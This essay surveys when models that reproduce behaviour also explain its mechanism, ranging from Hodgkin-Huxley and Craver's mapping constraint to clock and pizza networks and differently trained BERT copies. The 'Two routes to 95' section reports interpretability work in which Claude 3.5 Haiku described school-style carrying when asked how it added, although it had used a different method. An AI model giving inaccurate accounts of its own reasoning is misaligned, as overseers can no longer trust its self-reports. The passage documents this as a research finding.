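This model uses recordings from inside the brain, but it treats each neuron's response as an output to predict, so its internal steps need not resemble the mouse brain's. Yet what it learned about the responses helped to predict the neurons' anatomy, including their cell types and connections. The responses therefore contained evidence about physical structure, which the researchers could confirm only because they had an anatomical map of some of the same tissue.

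In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to human choices. They further trained Llama, a large language model, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. In almost all of the experiments, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted choices well in some experiments whose story or structure the researchers had changed.

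Jeffrey Bowers and several colleagues replied that Centaur is a model without a theory. In one of their tests of short-term memory, it could recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Centaur had matched people's choices in many experiments, but a model without this well-known human limit cannot be storing digits as people do.

A model like Centaur can still help people find explanations. Binz and his co-authors compared it with a simple theory of how people choose between products, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the theory did not. Those choices revealed patterns that the theory had missed, and the researchers used them to write a better theory that was still easy to understand. The explanation comes from the theory, and Centaur is used to measure how much predictable behaviour the theory still has to account for.

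The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, uses a medical example to distinguish prediction from explanation. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by increasing dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. A program could use patients' headaches to predict whose Parkinson's symptoms will improve. But if a patient took a painkiller that cured the headaches, those symptoms should still improve, and the program would wrongly predict that they wouldn't.

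The essay describes a popular way to connect the two ideas, which is to treat a causal explanation as a prediction that still holds when someone intervenes. It accepts that an explanation must pass this test, but adds that researchers have to measure and change a system's components to find out which predictions pass. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons, just as the number of sets of units that one could switch off in an image classifier grows exponentially with the number of units. For this reason, the essay also gives a pessimistic view of how far neuroscience's usual tools will help people understand artificial networks.

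The new predictive models have the same limitation as a model that perfectly predicts *Donkey Kong*. A network trained on recordings of the game's screen might learn to predict every pixel, but it would have no basis for predicting what the screen would show after someone removed a particular transistor, because every recording came from an undamaged chip. The simulation that Jonas and Kording used can predict the effect of removing any of the 3,510 transistors, although it does not explain why the removal has that effect.

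## When does a model that fits the behaviour also explain it?

A slide rule can match a person's answers to multiplication problems without explaining how the person got them. Sliding one of its logarithmic scales along the other adds log 2 to log 3 and gives log 6, but most people don't multiply by adding lengths. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) uses this example in an influential attempt to say what a model needs, besides a good match, to explain behaviour.

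Craver treats the behaviour to be modelled as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A model is phenomenally adequate if its inputs and outputs correspond to those of the real system and are related in the same way, closely enough for the modeller's purposes. It is a phenomenal model if it represents nothing of what produces the outputs. The modeller decides which inputs and outputs to include, such as fatigue as an input or waste heat as an output. The more the modeller includes, the fewer models fit.

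A model can predict accurately without explaining anything. People can predict the sunrise from a rooster's body clock or a storm from a falling barometer, but neither the clock nor the barometer causes the event. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted where the planets would appear, and Balmer's formula predicted new spectral lines of hydrogen. Craver counts both as phenomenal models, which describe a phenomenon without explaining it.

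### Incomplete models and wrong ones

A mechanism sketch describes some of a mechanism's parts and activities but leaves gaps. Words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide the gaps. A psychologist who draws an arrow from a box labelled "memory" to a box labelled "decision" may have little idea what process the arrow stands for. Craver accepts such words as placeholders, but thinks they give an illusion of understanding once people forget that the details are missing. A phenomenal model is the extreme case, because it treats the whole mechanism as a single black box. A description of every relevant detail would be too long for anyone to use, so scientists normally aim for something in between.

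A model can also be complete but wrong. A how-possibly model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, while a how-actually model describes the parts that do produce it. The wiring diagram of a right-first adder is a how-possibly model of a left-first adder. The diagram has no gaps and predicts every sum of non-negative numbers, but it misdescribes how the left-first adder works.

More data on behaviour can eliminate some how-possibly models, just as testing negative inputs can distinguish the two adders. Craver recommends finding out what prevents the behaviour, what alters it, what by-products it has and what happens under unnatural conditions. He also wants independent evidence that the parts exist. Researchers should be able to detect them by several unrelated methods, use them to change other things, and show that altering them alters the behaviour of the whole.

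### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned these ideas into a rule called the model-to-mechanism-mapping constraint, or 3M. It requires the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables to correspond to causal relations between the parts.

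The equations *s* = *a* + *b* and *y* = *s* + *c* meet this requirement for the left-first adder, because *s* is the activation of a middle unit and changing it changes the output. They also give the right totals for the right-first adder, but they fail the requirement there because no unit holds *a* + *b*. The single equation *y* = *a* + *b* + *c* has no variable for anything inside either network.

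One of Kaplan and Craver's own cases is a 1985 model of finger movements by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz. If people move their index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, the fingers abruptly switch to mirror-image movement. The model is

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=-a\sin\varphi-2b\sin 2\varphi$$

where φ is the phase difference between matching muscles of the two hands. It is π for parallel movement and 0 for mirror-image movement. Small deviations from π grow at a rate of *a* − 4*b*, so they die out only while *b* is more than a quarter of *a*. If *b*/*a* falls as people speed up, the equation gives the sudden switch. But *a* and *b* don't stand for any nerve or muscle, so on Kaplan and Craver's view the model only redescribes the switch.

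Craver argues that the mapping matters even when a model's predictions are right. He draws on the philosopher James Woodward, for whom an explanation lets us say what would happen if things were different. A phenomenal model can answer some questions about what would happen. Snell's law, for example, gives the angle at which light leaves the boundary between water and glass for any angle at which it arrives, but it doesn't explain why light bends. A model of the mechanism shows why such a relation holds and therefore when it would fail, so it covers more situations and gives people more control.

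Craver illustrates the difference with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees. The chimpanzees could use a stick to get a peanut out of a clear tube, but when Povinelli used a tube with a trap in its floor, only three of seven learned to push from the side that avoided the trap. He then turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless, and those three still pushed from the same side. They seemed to have learned where to put the stick without learning why it mattered.

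This is a good argument for wanting models of mechanisms, but it makes the difference partly one of degree, since phenomenal models also answer some questions, though fewer. A proposed mapping can also be wrong. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) proposes a scale for judging simulations, on which a mapping turns a phenomenal model into a candidate mechanism. Researchers still have to find out whether the real system works that way.

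### The equations for a nerve impulse

Philosophers have argued most about a model that won its inventors a Nobel Prize. A nerve impulse, or action potential, is a brief spike in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. The voltage is normally about −60 to −70 millivolts, rises to about +35 and then falls back. In *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) used the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre wide enough to take an electrode. Their voltage clamp held the membrane at a chosen voltage and measured the current needed to keep it there. They found that sodium ions flowing in cause the rise and potassium ions flowing out cause the fall, and they wrote the total current as

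$$I=C_M\frac{dV}{dt}+\bar g_K n^4(V-V_K)+\bar g_{Na}m^3h(V-V_{Na})+\bar g_l(V-V_l)$$

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of other ions. Each of these three is a conductance multiplied by a driving force, the difference between the voltage *V* and the voltage at which that ion would stop flowing. Hodgkin and Huxley measured the maximum conductances, the terms with bars. The variables *n*, *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1 and determine the share of the maximum available at each moment. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the formulas for *n*, *m* and *h* to fit their recordings.

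All three variables follow an equation of the same form, such as

$$\frac{dn}{dt}=\alpha_n(1-n)-\beta_n n$$

where the rates α and β depend on voltage. The fourth power of *n* accounts for an odd feature of the potassium recordings. After a step up in voltage, the conductance rises slowly at first and then faster, but after a step back down it falls exponentially from the start. If *n* rises as 1 − *e*^(−*t*/τ), then *n*⁴ is only 0.001 after a fifth of the time τ, 0.16 after τ and 0.82 after 3τ. If *n* falls as *e*^(−*t*/τ), then *n*⁴ falls as *e*^(−4*t*/τ), which is also exponential but four times as fast.

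The formula suggests a mechanism. If potassium could cross only where four particles in the membrane had all moved into position, and each did so independently with probability *n*, the share of open sites would be *n*⁴. Similarly, *m*³*h* would describe three particles that let sodium through and one that blocks it. Hodgkin and Huxley mentioned this picture but warned that the success of their equations was not evidence for it. They wrote that the equations should not be taken for "anything more than an empirical description" of the changes in permeability, and that very different equations would probably have predicted the nerve's behaviour equally well.

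Later experiments justified the caution. *Enhancing the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations* (2015) describes the first independent experiments to confirm the model, in which *n*⁶ fitted the potassium current best. The potassium channel turned out to have four subunits, so inferring their number from the best-fitting power would have given the wrong answer.

### Did the equations explain the impulse?

Craver takes the 1952 warning literally. He thinks *n*, *m* and *h* reproduce the changes in conductance without explaining what causes them, just as Ptolemy's circles reproduced the paths of the planets. A table of conductances would also have predicted the impulse. An equation alone doesn't specify which variables are causes. A formula relates a pendulum's length to its period, but people can change the period by changing the length, not the length by changing the period. Hodgkin and Huxley did know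 that ions cross the membrane and change its voltage. Craver accepts this background knowledge as a sketch of the mechanism, but one that leaves out how the conductance changes.

Levy (2014), in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, points out that the next sentence of the 1952 paper makes a much bolder claim, that fairly simple permeability changes are "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" that the equations fit. Levy thinks Hodgkin and Huxley deliberately left molecular details out of the model because those details don't affect what it is meant to explain. The model needs only a great many gates, each either open or shut, that respond to voltage independently of each other.

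Suppose there are *N* gates, each with conductance γ when open, and each is open with probability *p*. Their total conductance averages *Nγp*, and the typical size of its fluctuations, as a share of that average, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

A single gate's conductance jumps between 0 and γ, but with 10,000 gates and *p* = 0.16, the total typically fluctuates by only about 2 per cent, so the membrane's conductance changes smoothly. This explains how small random events add up to a regular impulse, whatever the gates are made of. Hodgkin and Huxley also had some evidence for separate gates. They looked for the electrical signature of molecules carrying ions across the membrane and didn't find it. Warming the axon made the conductance change faster without raising its maximum, as expected if the number of gates stayed the same.

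Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, argues that the equations were a causal explanation from the start. They represent the sodium current's turning on (*m*) and shutting off (*h*) as separate processes, which implies that it should be possible to stop the second without stopping the first. In 1973 Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas did this with an enzyme inside the axon. But the shutting-off process doesn't itself depend on voltage in the way the equations imply. Pence argues that a model can't be wrong about the effects of an intervention unless it makes claims about causes. A fitted curve can also fail on new data, but one that didn't distinguish the two processes would have made no prediction about an experiment that removed one and left the other.

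*The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that the 1952 papers never mention ion channels. In the late 1960s, some prominent scientists still asked speakers to declare that the word "channel" had no mechanistic implications. About a decade later, a new technique, the patch clamp, let researchers record the current through a single channel. The current switched on and off in random steps, and the sum of several hundred recordings looked like the current through a whole cell. Levy thinks this confirmed the picture of independent gates before anyone knew the structure of a channel.

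Structural studies then showed that in some channels, a ball of protein on a flexible chain swings into the pore and blocks it. Someone who knows this can predict that cutting the chain will keep the channel from shutting off, or that a smaller ball may not block it. No one could derive these predictions from the equations, which have no variables for the chain or the size of the ball.

Pence suggests that the two sides are explaining different things. "Action potential" can mean the spike in voltage, which Hodgkin and Huxley explained, or the whole molecular process, which they only sketched. Singam and Saraswat (2025), in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?*, disagree. They argue that causal claims are explanatory because they help people control things, and that molecular details do this too, so the model is incomplete without them. The details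 do give more control, but every explanation leaves some parts unexplained, so by this standard few explanations in biology would be complete.

Pence's distinction seems the better way to judge the model. The equation for *n* is a phenomenal model of potassium conductance, and it is also part of a good explanation of the spike. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020) says mechanistic models are normally built this way, from descriptions of their parts. However, Hodgkin and Huxley got their descriptions by putting electrodes inside the axon, controlling its voltage and measuring the sodium and potassium currents separately, not by watching normal impulses.

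### Explanations that leave out the parts

Some philosophers reject the mapping requirement because psychologists often explain an ability without mentioning the brain. Robert Cummins called this functional analysis, which means breaking an ability into simpler ones and describing how they fit together. To explain how someone works out 27 × 14, for example, we might say that they multiply 27 by 4 to get 108, multiply 27 by 10 to get 270, and add the two results.

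Craver objects that Cummins sometimes seems to accept any series of steps from inputs to outputs, which would make a how-possibly model as good as a how-actually one. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver offered a compromise in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011), treating a functional analysis as a mechanism sketch that becomes a full explanation when someone fills in the missing structure.

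In *The Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models*, Weiskopf rejects this compromise. Psychological models have their own concepts, and researchers test them with different experiments from those they use for brain models. He thinks psychological models can explain even if their parts don't correspond neatly to parts of the brain. It is plausible that a step need not happen in one place, since many scattered cells might carry it out together. But the step must still happen. If the person really added up fourteen 27s, the analysis above is wrong about how they got 378, however independent psychology is from anatomy. A functional analysis is therefore a claim of strong equivalence, and correct answers are not enough to support it.

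Other explanations show why different systems behave alike. For example, very different fluids behave the same way near their critical points, where the distinction between liquid and gas disappears. Robert Batterman argues that a minimal model can explain this, because it comes with a demonstration that the differences between the fluids don't matter. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) applies Batterman's account to nerve cells.

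Some nerve cells start firing very slowly when the input current passes a threshold, and speed up smoothly as it increases. Their channels can differ greatly. Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell showed that detailed models of such cells all reduce, near the threshold, to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=(1-\cos\theta)+(1+\cos\theta)\,I$$

where θ is the cell's position in its firing cycle and *I* is the input above the threshold. Solving the equation gives one impulse every π/√*I* units of time, so four times the input doubles the firing rate. No single part of the cell corresponds to θ, and Ross concludes that the explanation doesn't fit Kaplan and Craver's framework.

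If someone had found the equation by fitting curves to firing rates, it would be only a phenomenal model. It explains why the cells behave alike because Ermentrout and Kopell derived it from models of the cells' mechanisms and could see which details dropped out. An explanation of this kind can leave out the parts, but someone must first know enough about them to tell that they can be left out.

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, defends explanations based on what a computation is good for. Many parts of the brain seem to perform the same few computations using different biological machinery. One is normalisation, in which a cell's response is roughly its own input divided by the total input to its neighbourhood:

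$$R_i=\frac{D_i}{\sigma+\sum_j D_j}$$

Suppose σ is 1 and a cell receives 10 units out of a total of 100. Its response is 0.099. If the light becomes ten times brighter, the response barely changes, to 0.0999. The cell can then use its limited range of firing rates to represent contrast instead of overall brightness. Chirimuuta argues that this efficiency explains why the brain normalises, and that studying the mechanism in each area adds little to that explanation. The argument is convincing about why cells perform the computation, but predicting what a drug will do to a particular area still requires knowing which mechanism that area uses.

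### Networks as models of the brain

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that some artificial neural networks qualify as explanations of the brain under a looser version of the mapping requirement, which they call 3M++. The original requirement seems to rule these networks out because their units lack most of the features of living cells. Cao and Yamins also add two conditions. The model must perform the task on new examples of the inputs that the real system receives, and the mapping from the model to an animal must be of the same kind as the mapping from one animal to another.

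The second condition is needed because no two brains are identical. In the higher visual areas of monkeys, a cell in one animal usually has no exact counterpart in another. Researchers instead try to predict its response to an image *x* from a weighted sum of the other animal's cells,

$$n_i^{T}(x)=\sum_j a_{ji}\,n_j^{S}(x)$$

where *S* and *T* are the two animals. If this is an acceptable way to match two monkeys, Cao and Yamins see no reason to demand a closer match between a monkey and a network.

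Networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories do quite well on this test, although they weren't trained to resemble a brain. Their early layers best predict early visual areas, their middle layers an intermediate area called V4, and their last layers the inferior temporal cortex, which helps animals recognise objects. The last layers predicted about half of the variation in the responses of inferior temporal cells. Cao and Yamins, using then unpublished estimates, put the figure at about 87 per cent after allowing for differences between monkeys. Models given perfect information about what was in each picture predicted the cells' responses less well, so getting the categories right doesn't fully explain the networks' success.

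The looser requirement still excludes models that match only behaviour. One seven-layer network learned to reproduce the input-output behaviour of a detailed simulation of a single brain cell. It predicted new data well, but its layers don't correspond to anything in the cell, so Cao and Yamins reject it as a mechanistic model, although it is made of the same kind of units as the visual networks. They would also reject a network that did the visual system's task with one enormous hidden layer, because it would lack that system's sequence of areas.

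However, a weighted sum is a weak test of whether two systems are organised alike. The chain and the side-by-side device are linear systems with identical outputs, and each internal variable of one is a weighted sum of the other's. They would pass the test perfectly, yet holding the first variable at zero cuts off the output of only one of them. Cao and Yamins have more evidence, since the order of the layers also matches the order of the brain areas, and they accept that weighted sums may be too permissive. But Kaplan and Craver also asked for matching causal relations, and researchers would have to intervene in both the network and the brain to establish those.

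### What a behavioural account of a network could explain

A purely behavioural account can explain a network's individual outputs by its inputs. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve loans, and we know its output for every possible application but nothing about its internal workings. We could tell a rejected applicant that the network would have approved the loan if their income had been £5,000 higher. On Woodward's view, this explains the decision because it shows what the decision depended on. Craver similarly accepts that Snell's law can explain why a beam of light bends by a particular angle.

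With information about the network's training, the account could also explain why the network computes this function rather than another. If its designers trained it to copy the decisions of loan officers who distrusted short employment histories, that would explain why it rejects people who have just changed jobs. This resembles Chirimuuta's kind of explanation and doesn't require anyone to examine the network's internals. But training optimises outputs only on the training examples, so it may not explain what the network does with loan applications very different from those examples.

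If several banks had trained different networks that made the same decisions, a minimal model might explain why the networks agree. Someone would first have to show that the differences between the networks don't matter, because matching outputs would establish only that the networks agree. For the adders, the associative law shows that the differences don't matter.

Cummins's most permissive remarks come closest to saying that a network's behaviour settles how it works, since on that reading any series of steps with the right results counts as an explanation. The wiring diagram of the right-first adder would then explain the left-first adder, even though it includes a step that the left-first adder never performs. Kaplan and Craver would reject that explanation, and so would Cao and Yamins. Anyone who wants to know what would happen if a middle unit failed should reject it too.

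## Do neural networks with the same behaviour work in different ways?

Somebody designed the left-first and right-first adders to give the same totals. Training might still produce only one kind of network for each task, in which case behaviour would be an excellent guide to mechanism in practice. Researchers can check this by training several networks to do the same task and looking inside them. They have done this most thoroughly with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

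### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, we add two numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. On a clock, where *p* = 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. The task has few enough inputs that researchers can test every pair and establish that a network never makes a mistake.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got almost all the others right too. They worked out from its weights and activations that it placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight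 line.

The network represents *a* by the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. It does the same for *b* and combines the two points using the identities

$$\begin{aligned}\cos w(a+b)&=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb\\ \sin w(a+b)&=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb\end{aligned}$$

Each possible answer *c* gets the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. On a single circle, some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network therefore used five circles, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. The five cosines all reach 1 only at the correct answer, so if the circles count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the next number up gets about −2.

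Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. The network's loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five waves from the final scores, and fell by 70 per cent when they kept only those waves. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units in the MLP layer with values calculated from trigonometric formulas, and the network remained just as accurate.

### Clocks and pizzas

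In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then trained similar networks with *p* = 59. Some were standard transformers, and others had their attention fixed to give every position the same weight. The researchers studied one network of each kind in detail. Both networks got every pair right and placed the numbers on circles, but the researchers concluded that they added differently. The standard transformer used the method Nanda's group had found, which Zhong and colleagues called the clock. The other used a method they called the pizza, because it works with points inside the circle.

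A pizza network takes the midpoint of the two numbers' points, which is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network has to find the direction of that line and double its angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is always within 0.17 of cos 2*t*, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The clock needs products such as cos *wa* cos *wb*, which attention can supply. The two methods give an answer *c* these scores:

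$$\text{clock: }\cos w(a+b-c)\qquad\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Suppose a network adds hours using one circle, with 12 o'clock at 0 degrees. To add 10 and 3, the clock method adds 300 degrees to 90 and gets 390, which is the same as 30, or 1 o'clock. The midpoint of the two points is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling 15 degrees also gives 30. The scores for this sum and two others are:

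| Sum | Answer | Clock: right answer, best wrong answer | Pizza: right answer, best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1, 0.87 | 0.97, 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1, 0.87 | 0.26, 0.22 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1, 0.87 | 0, 0 |

The pizza method fails on 10 + 4 because those hours are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, as it is for 11 + 5. More circles help, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left their pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of pairs right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. The clock network needed only three circles to get every pair right.

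Someone who saw only the answers these two networks chose could never tell them apart, but someone who also saw their numerical scores could, because a pizza network's score for the right answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. Zhong and colleagues used this to build a measure from the scores alone. It runs from 0, where the difference accounts for all the variation, to 1, where it accounts for none. The measure was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock. As with the heat from the two electrical boxes, recording more outputs rules out more candidate mechanisms. But nobody would have known what to look for in the scores without first working out the two methods.

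Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention from fixed to fully learned. Networks generally used the pizza method when attention was weak and the clock method when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention to use the clock. Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

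### One method or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same method. They compared this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about working out a number from its remainders. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

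A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so networks can use only an approximate version of this. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on it. Neighbours on one circle are scattered around the others, so a few circles are enough to single out the answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of *p*, and the number their networks used grew at about that rate. They found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention.

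They also disagreed with Nanda's group about the individual units. In the first layer after attention, they found that most units' totals, before ReLU, were close to

$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi')$$

with φ and φ′ as constants. This is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, while the clock method would already have multiplied the two.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the trained networks that Zhong's group had published. For each circle, they analysed all the units that used it as a group. In the supposed clock network, the units' totals formed the same filled disc as in the pizza network, and two numbers captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. They found the same similarity between the two kinds of network across hundreds of newly trained ones, and concluded that the clock is possible in theory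 but does not arise naturally in practice.

They still found differences between the two kinds of network. Some units in the standard transformers contained a wave in *a* + *b*, which the pizza method doesn't produce at that stage. One of the measures Zhong's group had used to tell clocks from pizzas also separated the two kinds fairly well, though not in every case.

The follow-up also found a clearer difference in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of adding or averaging them first. These networks keep four values for each circle (cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb* and sin *wb*), which trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the values for *a* to those for *b* flattens the torus into the pizza's disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues see the torus and the disc as two ways of carrying out the same overall calculation.

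Whether disc and torus networks count as having the same mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. Both fit the same outline, in which each circle narrows down the answer and the network combines the results. They differ under Buller's stricter test, because 3 + 10 and 10 + 3 give the same point on the disc but different points on the torus. A researcher could replace the values for *a* in a torus network without changing those for *b*. In a disc network, the same layer holds only their sum, so *a* can't be replaced separately. Modular addition is therefore still an example of networks that behave the same way but work differently, though the clock and the pizza are a weaker example than they seemed in 2023.

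### The same picture from different networks

Much larger differences appear in networks that produce pictures. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour. Running one on every pixel produces a picture that shows the network's whole behaviour at that resolution. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, so the researchers could see what every unit contributed.

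Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site altered and combined the networks that generated them to make the next 15. Users could also continue from pictures that others had published. Users had no fixed target, but one line of networks led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing its calculations. They then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked identical, but the two networks differed inside. The skull network had symmetrical patterns from its early layers onward, and separate units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network had irregular patterns that became symmetrical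 only at the output.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink, and most changes kept the picture symmetrical. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. They repeated the comparison with two other pictures, one of them an apple. In the bred apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained version, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

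Kumar and colleagues also varied weights in random combinations, to check whether the trained network was just as orderly but had its order spread across combinations of units. The difference remained. Networks made only of ReLU units were also disorderly inside after training. The published examples are a selection, which the researchers say is representative, and they have released all the others.

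These results are consistent with the theorems showing that a network's function can determine its weights, apart from symmetries that don't change the function. Those theorems require two networks of a suitable type to agree exactly on every input. The skull networks agree very closely at 65,536 pixels, so the theorems don't rule out their having very different weights.

Gradient descent doesn't always produce such disorder. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained networks to draw a butterfly from the same website while a second network tried to compress each unit's activations and reconstruct them. The drawing network had to minimise

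$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

where *L*<sub>task</sub> measures errors in the picture, *L*<sub>aux</sub> measures errors in the reconstruction, and λ sets how much the second kind counts. The resulting network drew nearly the same butterfly as one trained in the usual way, but its internal patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry much better. So a change in the training procedure can reorganise a network while barely affecting what it does.

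Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models contain similar disorder, which would make it harder for them to learn and to deal with unfamiliar problems. Three pictures are weak evidence for that, but much better evidence that a network's behaviour doesn't determine the effects of changing its parts. Knowing the colour of every pixel in the skull wouldn't let someone predict whether changing a weight would make the skull wink or scramble the image.

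### Equal scores on a test

The skull networks agree on nearly every input they were built for, but when people say that two language models behave alike, they often mean only that the models get similar scores on a test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how little similar scores can tell us. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and saw the same examples. They differed only in the random starting weights of a small added part and in the order of the examples.

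On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues also tested them for shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear in both sentences will classify it as implied. On questions like this, the copies scored from 0 to 66.2 per cent. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found a matching difference in the weights. Copies that relied on the shortcut formed a separate group from those that didn't, and moving between the groups meant passing through weights that performed worse on the task.

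These copies had different input-output mappings all along. Even on the standard questions, two models that each score 84 per cent could disagree on 32 per cent of them if they never got the same question wrong. The second test distinguished the copies by their outputs alone, just as a sixth trial revealed the strange polynomial in Flanagan's computer. No test of outputs could distinguish two networks that agree on every possible input.

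*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes addition modulo 5 with three training examples: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A network that stored these answers and one that learned to add would both get all three right, but their answers to the other 22 pairs would differ. Nanda's network first memorised its training pairs and did badly on the rest. Between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes through the data, its average error on the training pairs and on the others barely changed, but its mechanism was changing, and its answers to the training pairs came to depend more and more on the five waves. It suddenly got the other pairs right only after that.

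### Two routes to 95

Language models also do addition, though not necessarily by the method people learn at school. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two main paths running in parallel. One estimated the approximate total, while the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total must end in 5.

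The approximate size and the last digit together determine the total. If the rough path narrows it to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only one ends in 5. The last digit is the remainder after dividing by 10, so the model combined an exact remainder with an approximate size. Schools instead teach people to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method.

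Both methods give 95, so nobody could have told from the answer which one the model used. The model's explanation was also an output, and it described the wrong steps. The model presumably learned to explain addition from text people had written, but developed its own method while being trained to produce the right next word. Lindsey and colleagues traced the paths in a simplified copy of the model, so their account may leave out other things the model does, although they checked the paths by changing activations in the original.

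### When to expect the same mechanism

Despite these differences, networks that learn the same task often have a lot in common. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies of modular addition in which networks arranged the numbers in a circle. A circle needs only two dimensions, whereas an influential theory of classifiers predicts *p* − 1 for addition modulo *p*, or 112 when *p* = 113. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) takes it as established that circles appear reliably when training starts from random weights, and tries to explain why.

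Networks can also learn patterns that match existing human theories. In *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. Inside the networks, they found simple patterns that resembled parts of physicists' theories, including the extra stability of nuclei in which both numbers are even. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn physics from a network, but the pattern is so strong in the data that any accurate network must represent it somehow. Two networks that represent it could still calculate it by different steps.

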